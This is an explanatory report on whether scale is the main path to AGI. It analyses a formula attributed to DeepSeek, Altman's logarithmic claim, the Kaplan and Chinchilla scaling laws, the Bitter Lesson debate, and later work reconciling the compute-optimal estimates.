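# Model size, data and compute: whether scale is still the main path to AGI

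## DeepSeek's formula for AGI and what its terms mean

Scaling means improving an AI model by making it larger, training it on more data and using more computation to train it. Since about 2020 it has been the main strategy of the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict text and pick up many other skills in the process. Some researchers and executives expect scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Others think that developers will run short of data, money or electricity first, or that better methods matter more than greater scale.

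AGI has no agreed definition. This report uses the term to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some people require more. According to IT之家's *梁文锋加快布局物理 AI，DeepSeek 被曝小规模招聘具身智能人才*, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek advertised in October 2026 for a researcher on models that handle images as well as text. It told applicants that AGI would never stop at text and that models must come to understand the physical world.

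One compact version of the scaling view is a formula attributed to a DeepSeek recruitment notice, in which AGI equals model size times data times compute.

The formula resembles the language of several of the many recruitment notices DeepSeek published in 2026. On 25 June it advertised 33 jobs on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, under a title that translates roughly as "Looking for the shining you", and told readers that humanity is on the eve of AGI, according to 姜's *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？* (2026). In a later notice, for the team that plans and runs its data centres, DeepSeek wrote that every generation has its own infrastructure revolution, and that very large computing clusters are today's equivalent of railways, power grids and the internet. The Beijing Daily reporter 孙 (2026) quoted that passage in August in *DeepSeek，为何要招土木人才？*. In a listing for a data-centre design engineer,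 reprinted at length in 量子位's *DeepSeek开招土木老哥*, DeepSeek tells recruits that their decisions may affect tens of thousands of chips.

Neither 孙 nor 量子位 reproduces the formula, and 第一财经's account of the June notice, *DeepSeek计划所有部门扩招一倍，还开放了一个特别岗位* (2026), does not include it. Its exact wording, its date and the job it advertised therefore remain unconfirmed. The merits of the idea do not depend on these details, since many people outside DeepSeek hold a similar view. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, calls compute arguably the most important factor in AI progress, because laboratories with more of it develop better AI.

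### The terms

Model size, written N, is the number of parameters in a model. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are weights. The model multiplies an intermediate result by a weight before adding it to other results. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

Data, D, is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a short common word or a fragment of a longer one. A token from a physics textbook counts the same as one from a spam page, and a text the model reads twice counts twice.

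Compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. People often confuse this count with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview of the company's papers that appears on Martin Fowler's software website, makes this mistake in a footnote.

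The formula does not include the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, but researchers measure it whenever they study the other three terms. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a model that gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible for ordinary text because most sentences could continue in several ways.

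### How model size and data fix training compute

The three factors look like separate ingredients, but for the simplest kind of model two of them determine the third.

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Consider a single layer, which multiplies its input by a table of weights. Each weight costs one multiplication, and then one addition to put the result into a running sum. That makes 2 operations per parameter per token, and it covers the forward pass, which ends in a prediction. Training then works backwards through the layers to find out how each weight contributed to the error. For every layer this takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's input, which the layer below needs for its own correction. The other finds how the error depends on the weights themselves, so that the training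 procedure can adjust them. Together they cost about 4 operations per parameter per token. Forwards and backwards make 6, and over N parameters and D tokens the total is

C ≈ 6ND

The sign is "approximately equal" because the count leaves out some work, mainly part of attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. This part takes more computation as the text the model takes in at once gets longer.

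For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would finish in a little over 17 days.

DeepSeek's researchers used a slightly different form of this relation in their early work on a model named DeepSeek-LLM, when they studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. *The DeepSeek Series* recounts that they measured the model by M, the operations it performs per token, instead of by its parameters, and wrote C = M × D. Replacing M with 6N gives the familiar version.

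### The formula taken literally

If C = 6ND, then ND = C/6, and the product in the formula becomes

N × D × C = C²/6

Model size and data have dropped out, so for a dense model the value of the formula depends only on the training compute, not on how the laboratory divided it between parameters and tokens. The earlier budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP could train a model of 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, a model of 10 trillion parameters on only 10 billion tokens, or a model of 1 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens. All three score 6 × 10⁴⁶, but nobody who trains models would expect them to perform alike. The literal formula can't show which division works best, and that question became a research field of its own.

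Another problem is that the product grows with the square of compute. Doubling compute multiplies the product by four, and doubling both model size and data multiplies it by sixteen, since compute then rises fourfold. If the left-hand side measured intelligence in any ordinary sense, each extra unit of compute would add more intelligence than the one before. The product's units are parameters times tokens times operations, and the formula doesn't give a value at which a system becomes AGI.

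The formula also leaves out data quality and methods, so two laboratories with the same N, D and C get the same score even if one has cleaner data, a better training procedure and a better model design. A supporter could add a fourth factor for the efficiency of the methods, but the score would then depend largely on how large that factor can grow. The omission is odd in a formula credited to DeepSeek, which, as 孙 notes, made its name by getting better models out of fewer chips through improvements in algorithms and engineering.

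There are two ways to keep compute as a separate factor, and DeepSeek's practice gives some support to both. One relies on the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek uses. Each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active ones, so training compute depends on the active parameters, not the total. If N stands for the total, and the total is s times the number of active parameters, the product is s × C²/6. Model size then has some independent effect, but a suspicious one, because a laboratory could raise its score without limit by adding parameters that hardly any token uses.

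Alternatively, "compute" may mean computing capacity rather than training compute. The usual Chinese word for it, 算力 (literally "calculating power"), commonly refers to the machines a company can call on, and that is plainly its meaning in the data-centre notice. Besides the training run that produces a model, this capacity is used for failed experiments and, above all, for running the finished model. Running a model takes only the forward pass, about 2 operations per parameter per token, so a dense model trained on D tokens has used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed another 3D tokens. If "compute" means capacity, N and D no longer determine C, so the formula is no longer redundant, though it still doesn't account for differences in method between laboratories.

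### The looser reading

The formula comes from a job advertisement, so it was probably meant loosely. The multiplication sign may only mean that the three inputs are complements, so that each is worth more when the others are plentiful and a shortage of any one limits what the others can contribute. Multiplication is an extreme case of this, because if any factor is zero, the product is zero.

The idea makes sense for language models. A small model can store only a little of what a large dataset could teach it, while a large model trained on little text can memorise that text and learn few general patterns. Both need chips for training, and the chips are useless without a model and data. The formula also helps explain a company's staffing. 姜 lists posts for engineers who prepare pre-training data, the text for the first and largest stage of training, alongside posts for people who build computing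 clusters and the software that trains models on them. The formula may be closer to a description of how a company divides its work than to a scientific law.

Strictly, though, multiplication is too weak to express the idea that the scarcest input sets the limit, because more of one input can always make up for less of another. Half the data with twice the parameters gives the same product, and so does a thousandth of the data with a thousand times the parameters. A minimum would express the idea, since output would then depend only on whichever of the three inputs is furthest behind. The evidence points somewhere between a product and a minimum. In the equation that researchers fitted to losses in 2022, a shortage of either data or parameters adds its own penalty, which a surplus of the other cannot remove.

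The looser reading also leaves room for things the three letters do not measure, such as the range of the data. DeepSeek's June job openings included product managers for specialised data in less widely spoken languages, medicine and law. 姜 takes this as a sign that DeepSeek is broadening its data as well as adding parameters. This inference rests on job titles, so it deserves only modest weight, but a company that cared only about the size of D would have little reason to hire specialists in medical text.

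There is stronger evidence that DeepSeek's leadership does not regard the three quantities as the whole route to AGI. In May 2026 the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly described that route to investors as a series of stages. According to IT之家, the stages are language models, chain of thought (written reasoning before an answer), agents that carry out tasks, continual learning, systems that improve themselves, and finally AI with a physical body. None of these is a quantity, though each may well need a great deal of compute, and a believer in scale can reply that bigger models make the later stages possible. But if Liang's list is right, somebody has to invent or perfect a method at each stage, and we can't predict from N, D and C how long that will take.

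### Altman's logarithm

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a rival formula in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By resources he mainly meant training compute, data and the compute for running the model. He didn't list model size, but this matters little for a dense model because training compute and data already determine its size.

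If intelligence follows the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP brings the same improvement as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, but the second step takes ten times as much additional compute. Under the DeepSeek formula, taken literally, each tenfold increase multiplies the result by a hundred. Anyone deciding whether to build a larger data centre would therefore get opposite forecasts, since each further dollar buys more improvement than the last under DeepSeek's formula and less under the logarithmic law. Altman did not see diminishing returns as a reason to stop. He argued in the same essay that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, which could justify spending more on each step. The logarithmic law could hold even if this economic claim were false.

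The two formulas conflict less than they appear to. For a dense model, the logarithm of DeepSeek's product is 2 log C minus a constant, which is linear in the logarithm of compute, as in Altman's claim. The formulas therefore rank all dense models in the same order and disagree only about the distances between them. Those distances mean nothing until someone specifies what the scale measures, which could be loss, test scores or the length of the tasks a model can complete. These measures may change at different rates, so "intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources" could be true of one and false of another.

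Two questions therefore have to be settled by measurement. The first is whether scale predicts ability, which requires both that loss falls in a regular way as N, D and C grow and that lower loss brings the skills people associate with AGI. The second is to what extent better algorithms, which neither formula includes, can substitute for more parameters, data and chips.

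## 2017 to 2020: prediction error is found to fall with scale

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the first broad evidence that error falls in a regular way as training data grows. The researchers studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they took a leading model design and drew random samples of the task's training data, each about twice the size of the last. They searched for the model size that did best on each sample, then tested the best models on examples that no model had trained on. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

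In all four fields the error followed a power law. If D is the amount of training data, a power law has the form

error = k / D^α

where k and α are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. Multiplying the data by a given factor then cuts the error by the same percentage wherever one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log k − α log D, the equation of a straight line. So on a chart where each step along either axis is a multiplication by ten, the results fall on a straight line, and the exponent α is the steepness of its descent.

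The rate at which error fell with more data differed greatly between tasks. The exponent was about 0.30 for speech recognition, 0.13 for translation and 0.066 for predicting the next word. Doubling the data cut the error by 19% in speech recognition but by 4.5% in word prediction. Halving the error would take about ten times as much data in speech recognition and about 36,000 times as much in word prediction. Most earlier theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the measured ones were so much smaller.

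They also found that better methods moved the line down without making it steeper. With more data, two quite different network designs for word prediction improved at almost the same rate. In models that predicted single characters, a different procedure for adjusting the parameters lowered the error by about 5% at every dataset size. Because the line is so shallow, achieving the same reduction through data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data. When two lines are parallel, the better method reduces the data needed by the same factor at every scale.

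The straight line holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object, the image models did no better than guessing. With enough data, error must stop falling before it reaches zero, because some examples are mislabeled and others are ambiguous. The Baidu team reached that point only in toy problems.

### The three exponents

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, related error to model size and data together. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured all three quantities in DeepSeek's formula. They worked mainly with transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's chatbots, and their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. These counts exclude the parameters that turn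 tokens into numbers, because including them blurred the trend. The team trained the models on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for.

To measure the effect of one input, an experimenter has to make sure that the others are not limiting the model's performance. Kaplan and colleagues tested the effect of model size by training models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. The dataset was large enough that only the very largest models showed any sign of memorising the text instead of learning from it. To test the effect of data, they trained a single large model, with about 700 million parameters, on smaller and smaller portions of the text, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell.

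The team used a different method for compute, because each training run passes through many levels of compute. For each level, they picked the model with the lowest loss across all the runs, which gave an exponent of 0.057. However, every run had processed the same amount of text between parameter updates, which wasted some compute. Correcting for this gave an exponent of 0.050, which the team recommended for predictions.

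| Input increased | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | loss falls 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Tokens (D) | 0.095 | loss falls 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute (C) | 0.050 | loss falls 11% | about 1 million times |

Each row applies only when the other inputs are plentiful, and the compute row also requires that the laboratory divide its compute well between model size and data. The team advised putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. Other researchers corrected this advice in 2022.

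When one input runs short, the gains from the others fade. The team fitted a single equation to model size and data together:

L(N, D) = [ (N₀/N)^(0.076/0.103) + D₀/D ]^0.103

Here N₀ is 6.4 × 10¹³ parameters and D₀ is 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens. The data exponent is slightly higher in this joint fit. For a training set of 22 billion tokens, the equation predicts a loss of 2.37 with 1 billion parameters, 2.12 with 10 billion, 2.02 with 100 billion and about 2.00 with an infinite number. These figures extend the equation beyond the models that the team trained, but they clearly show that adding parameters helps less and less when the amount of data is fixed. This pattern fits the looser reading of DeepSeek's formula better than the literal one, under which each tenfold increase in parameters would raise the score a hundredfold.

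### Shape and size

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether a transformer's shape matters when its number of parameters is fixed. A transformer can have many narrow layers or a few wide ones. A model with 6 layers, each 4,288 units wide, reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers, each 1,600 units wide. Loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes, and the team concluded that performance depends strongly on scale and weakly on shape.

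This result became an argument for spending effort on scale rather than on design, but the strength of that argument depends on whether improvements are measured in loss or in compute. With a compute exponent of 0.050, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times the compute, so a design change that achieved the same reduction could nearly halve the cost of a training run. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, even small improvements in method are valuable, provided that they persist in larger models.

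### What the compute exponent implies

An exponent of 0.050 means ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, times the compute. This factor is sensitive to the exponent. With the uncorrected value of 0.057, it would be about 190,000.

If a model gives the right token an average probability of 10% (using the geometric mean), a tenfold increase in compute raises that average to about 13%, and a millionfold increase raises it to about 32%.

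These results give advocates of scale considerable support. The trend held across eight orders of magnitude in compute, with no sign of deviation at the upper end. A laboratory could train small models cheaply and extrapolate from them to estimate how a large one would perform, which is unusual in a field where new ideas often fail. The models also improved on text unlike their training data, such as books and Wikipedia, almost in parallel with their improvement on web pages.

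The same line can also support a sceptical reading, because each further 11% cut in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in spending or in the efficiency of chips and methods. Kaplan and colleagues noted that a power law implies diminishing returns. Under this law, Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources would hold exactly if "intelligence" meant the negative logarithm of the loss, but the measurements don't show that this is the right definition.

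The two sides mostly accept the same curve but disagree about how much a lower loss matters. An 11% reduction would be an excellent return on ten times the money if the model had to learn arithmetic or follow an argument to achieve it, but a poor one if the model only became slightly better at guessing common words. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, either change could produce the same reduction.

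The loss cannot fall to zero, because ordinary text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws would eventually contradict each other, since the compute law would predict a lower loss than the available data could support. They estimated that this would happen at a loss of roughly 1.7, with about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, though they thought the last three figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They guessed that 1.7 might be close to the lowest loss possible for natural language.

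If so, a model with a loss of 2.0 could lower it by at most 0.3, the part above the floor. A follow-up study, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), treats the floor as a separate constant and finds that the part above it follows a power law in compute, for images and video as well as text. On this view, a drop from 2.0 to 1.85 is only 7.5% of the total but half of what the model had left to learn. This helps the case for scale, since a small change in the total may be a large change in the part that training can reduce, but it also means that pure text prediction can improve only until it reaches the floor.

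Nobody had a solid theory of why the power laws held, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that without one it was hard to tell when to trust them. The best available test was to train a much larger model.

### GPT-3 as a test of the prediction

OpenAI did so within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier dense language model, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives a training compute of about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the team's own figure. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects the model's size to the advice to favour parameters over data.

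Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller models alongside GPT-3, starting at 125 million parameters. When they plotted loss against compute, the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure. Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would keep improving, so this was a test the law could have failed. The test was not independent, because several people worked on both papers, so agreement with other groups is reassuring. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), a later account of Rosenfeld's research, describes the OpenAI results on language as very similar to its own but at a much larger scale.

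Brown and colleagues also tested whether the lower loss would bring useful skills. Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the parameters unchanged and put solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt. They called this few-shot learning. Average performance over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt included examples.

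GPT-3's results on LAMBADA bore directly on the argument about scale. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when the right word depends on the whole passage. Other researchers had pointed out that a recent doubling of model size had raised the best score by only 1.5 percentage points, and had argued that larger machines and datasets were not the way forward. GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 76% without any examples and to 86% with them. Part of the test had leaked into its training data, but its score was almost the same on the passages that had not leaked.

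GPT-3 correctly answered 71% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA from memory, more than a specially trained system that could look things up. It got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, got only half of the two-digit additions right. Researchers would later dispute jumps of this kind. The team found fewer than 1% of the test's three-digit additions in the training data, so memorization explains little of the success.

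GPT-3 did poorly on other tests. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while the best specially trained system scored 89.0. It did no better than chance on one SuperGLUE task, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The loss had fallen almost exactly as predicted, but the prediction did not cover which skills the model would gain.

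Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure prediction would run into limits, partly because training weights every token equally and partly because a model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world. They suggested adding reinforcement learning, goals learned from people, and images. They noted that GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

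Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, had already made a broader case for computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Drawing on 70 years of AI research rather than on fitted curves, he argued that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin.

His reasoning starts from the falling price of computing. A researcher planning a project tends to assume that the available computing power will stay the same, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first and is satisfying to do. But within a few years far more computing power becomes available, and methods that rely on human knowledge are often too complicated to use it, so simpler methods overtake them.

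Sutton gave four examples. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. He concluded that two kinds of method, search and learning, seem able to use any amount of computation, and that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered.

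Sutton's examples are strong, but they are all successes chosen in hindsight, and he did not discuss projects that spent heavily on computation and failed. The examples also come from fields where it is fairly easy to tell whether an answer is right. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that Sutton's approach keeps winning but asks where the class of problems suited to search and learning ends.

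The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied to Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection was that people still contribute their knowledge, but at different points in the process. Image-recognition networks work well because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. If a network had to learn this, training would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Brooks argues that people also build in knowledge when they choose the network's structure, assemble the training set and decide what its labels should record.

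Brooks also had practical objections. People can often learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from millions, which suggested to him that something was missing. Improvements in chips were slowing down, and training had become so expensive that only very large companies could afford it. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count everything that went into a solution, including human ingenuity.

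Only some of these objections weaken Sutton's argument. Slower progress in chips threatens his premise that computation keeps getting cheaper, although a company can compensate by spending more. GPT-3 took almost ten times the training compute of T5-11B, a large Google model from the previous year, and chips could not have improved nearly that much in the time between them. High cost affects who can do the research and whether it is worthwhile, but an expensive method may still perform best. GPT-3's few-shot results partly answered the objection about examples, since the model could do some made-up tasks after seeing only a few. It did so only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens, and Brown and colleagues could not tell how far it was learning a new task and how far it was recognising one from its training.

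Brooks's central objection is more effective against a stronger claim than Sutton's, namely that compute alone suffices and any reasonable learning method will reach AGI if it is large enough. DeepSeek's formula, taken literally, implies something close to this, because it has no term for the method. Sutton argued that methods able to use more computation overtake those that cannot, which still leaves people to find such methods. He also mentioned that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, including the one Brooks described.

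Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same data as their transformers. LSTMs are also a general learning method, and they too improved as they grew. They predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but fell behind on later tokens, where a good prediction depends on using a long stretch of earlier text.

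## From 2022: how to divide compute between model size and data

After GPT-3, developers mostly made their models larger without using more text. By early 2022 the largest dense model, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but had processed only 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3. This matched Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most new compute into model size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong.

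"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", a 2022 paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so that whenever one doubles, the other doubles too. Researchers call a split of compute between model size and data compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The conclusion was based on training over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

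### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues first trained models of each size for four different durations, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. They then fitted power laws to show how the best model size and number of tokens grow with compute.

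They also fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes with each. Under a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer tokens. Plotting final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget, with the best size at the bottom. Models below that size were too small to learn much from their data, and models above it had too few tokens for their size.

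Finally, they fitted one equation for the loss to the results of all these runs and calculated the best split from it.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run at each compute level | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Valleys at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
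| Fitted loss equation | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the tokens |

The first of these estimates implies that a model of GPT-3's size needs about 3.7 trillion training tokens to be compute-optimal, twelve times as many as GPT-3 received. The team also noticed that at high compute budgets the best model size grew slightly more slowly than a power law predicts, so even their own rule may overestimate the best size.

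### The loss equation

The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, since even a perfectly trained model of that size falls short of the perfect predictor. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only a sample of the language, with a limited number of updates, which keeps the model from reaching the best loss its parameters would allow.

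Doubling the parameters cuts the model term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by 18%. Neither change affects the other term. As either term shrinks, adding more of the same input reduces the loss by less and less. In a product, by contrast, doubling one input has the same proportional effect however scarce the others are.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion on Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They trained another model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. The equation gives the following losses for the two models and for a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between size and data.

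| | Parameters | Tokens | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from having too little training data. Even a model with infinitely many parameters would reach a loss of only 1.94 on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, which is no better than Chinchilla's. The equation also implies that a better split of compute, with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion tokens, would match Gopher's loss with less than a third of its compute.

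The equation also predicts different losses for the three models for which DeepSeek's formula, taken literally, gives the same result. Each takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The predicted loss is 1.94 with 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, 2.09 with 1 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, and 2.36 with 10 trillion parameters and 10 billion tokens. A well-proportioned model could reach 2.36 with about 700 times less compute. The second and third models lie far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, so their exact losses are doubtful.

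### Chinchilla against Gopher

Despite a gain of only 0.05 in loss, Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Professional forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad set of unusual tests, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. On difficult reading-comprehension questions, it scored 82.3% against 71.6%.

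The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla was trained with a somewhat better procedure for updating the parameters than Gopher, and its text was cut into tokens differently. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that four times as much training text is more likely to include test passages, so they put less weight on tests of pure text prediction. Chinchilla and Gopher were also their only comparable runs at large scale. Still, the gains were large and appeared in nearly every kind of test. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests the two shared, with less than a seventh of its parameters, and it took about a quarter of the compute to run that Gopher did.

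### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference on the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and a model does best if it has fallen almost all the way by the end. Kaplan and colleagues had planned the same long decline for every run. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs perform worse than they could have, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

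Later work points to other causes. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the older result and then corrected its method one step at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from 0.88, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting it for their fixed batch size (the number of tokens a model processes between updates).

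| Change to the method | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the decline of the learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate, batch size and one other setting to model size, without any decline | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. This step takes up much of a small model's computation, so leaving it out of the count made the smallest models appear to use as little as a tenth of the compute they actually used.

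The warm-up is the period at the start of training when developers raise the learning rate from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was longer than the entire best training run for some small models, so these had to process extra tokens to finish it. At larger scale the warm-up no longer mattered, so the best number of tokens seemed to grow slowly, and it appeared best to use most of any extra compute for larger models. The old batch size caused a similar problem, because it left the best small models with only a few hundred updates.

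Matching the learning rate's decline to each run barely changed the result, and the final setup reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. This rules out the original explanation as the main one.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the difference to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. Pearce and Song estimate that these make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, and more in smaller models. Their share shrinks as a small model grows, so the counted parameters rise faster than the total. Pearce and Song simulated losses from Chinchilla's equation, using Kaplan and colleagues' counting method and range of model sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. With real models, they got 0.74 using that method and 0.49 counting all parameters.

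Those models had fewer than 5 million parameters, so the experiments by Porian and colleagues are better evidence on how much each cause contributed. The two teams agree on the corrected exponent, which matters more for planning. The original error came from details that matter only in small models, but developers then extrapolated it to models hundreds of times larger than any in the study. Using small training runs to plan a large one carries the same risk.

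### The corrected fit

The loss equation published with Chinchilla gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at the model's compute budget, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained it on 20, in line with their other two estimates. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues investigated this discrepancy for Epoch AI in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart.

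Refitting the equation to these points gave

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Besiroglu and colleagues also found two mistakes behind the published values. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, as they later confirmed. The early stop explains why their stated margins of error were so small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

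The refit strengthens the main conclusion. It gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size and an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two estimates. For a fixed amount of compute, loss is lowest when α times the model term equals β times the data term, because a 1% increase in parameters then lowers the loss by as much as the matching cut in data raises it. Chinchilla meets this condition under the refit, where both products are about 0.028. With the published values, the model product is still 0.028 but the data product is 0.046, which wrongly suggests that Chinchilla needed more data.

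The predicted benefit of dividing compute better shrinks. Gopher's predicted loss barely changes, but Chinchilla's rises to 1.97. Matching Gopher with a better split now takes about half of Gopher's compute, instead of less than a third.

The floor of 1.82 also changes how steep the returns to scale look. In the refit, the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.178. Ten times the compute removes about a third of it, and 50 times the compute removes half. Kaplan and colleagues had no floor in their compute law, which is partly why their exponent for the total loss was much smaller. These figures depend on the estimate of the floor, which has a standard error of 0.03, and Chinchilla's loss was only 0.16 above it.

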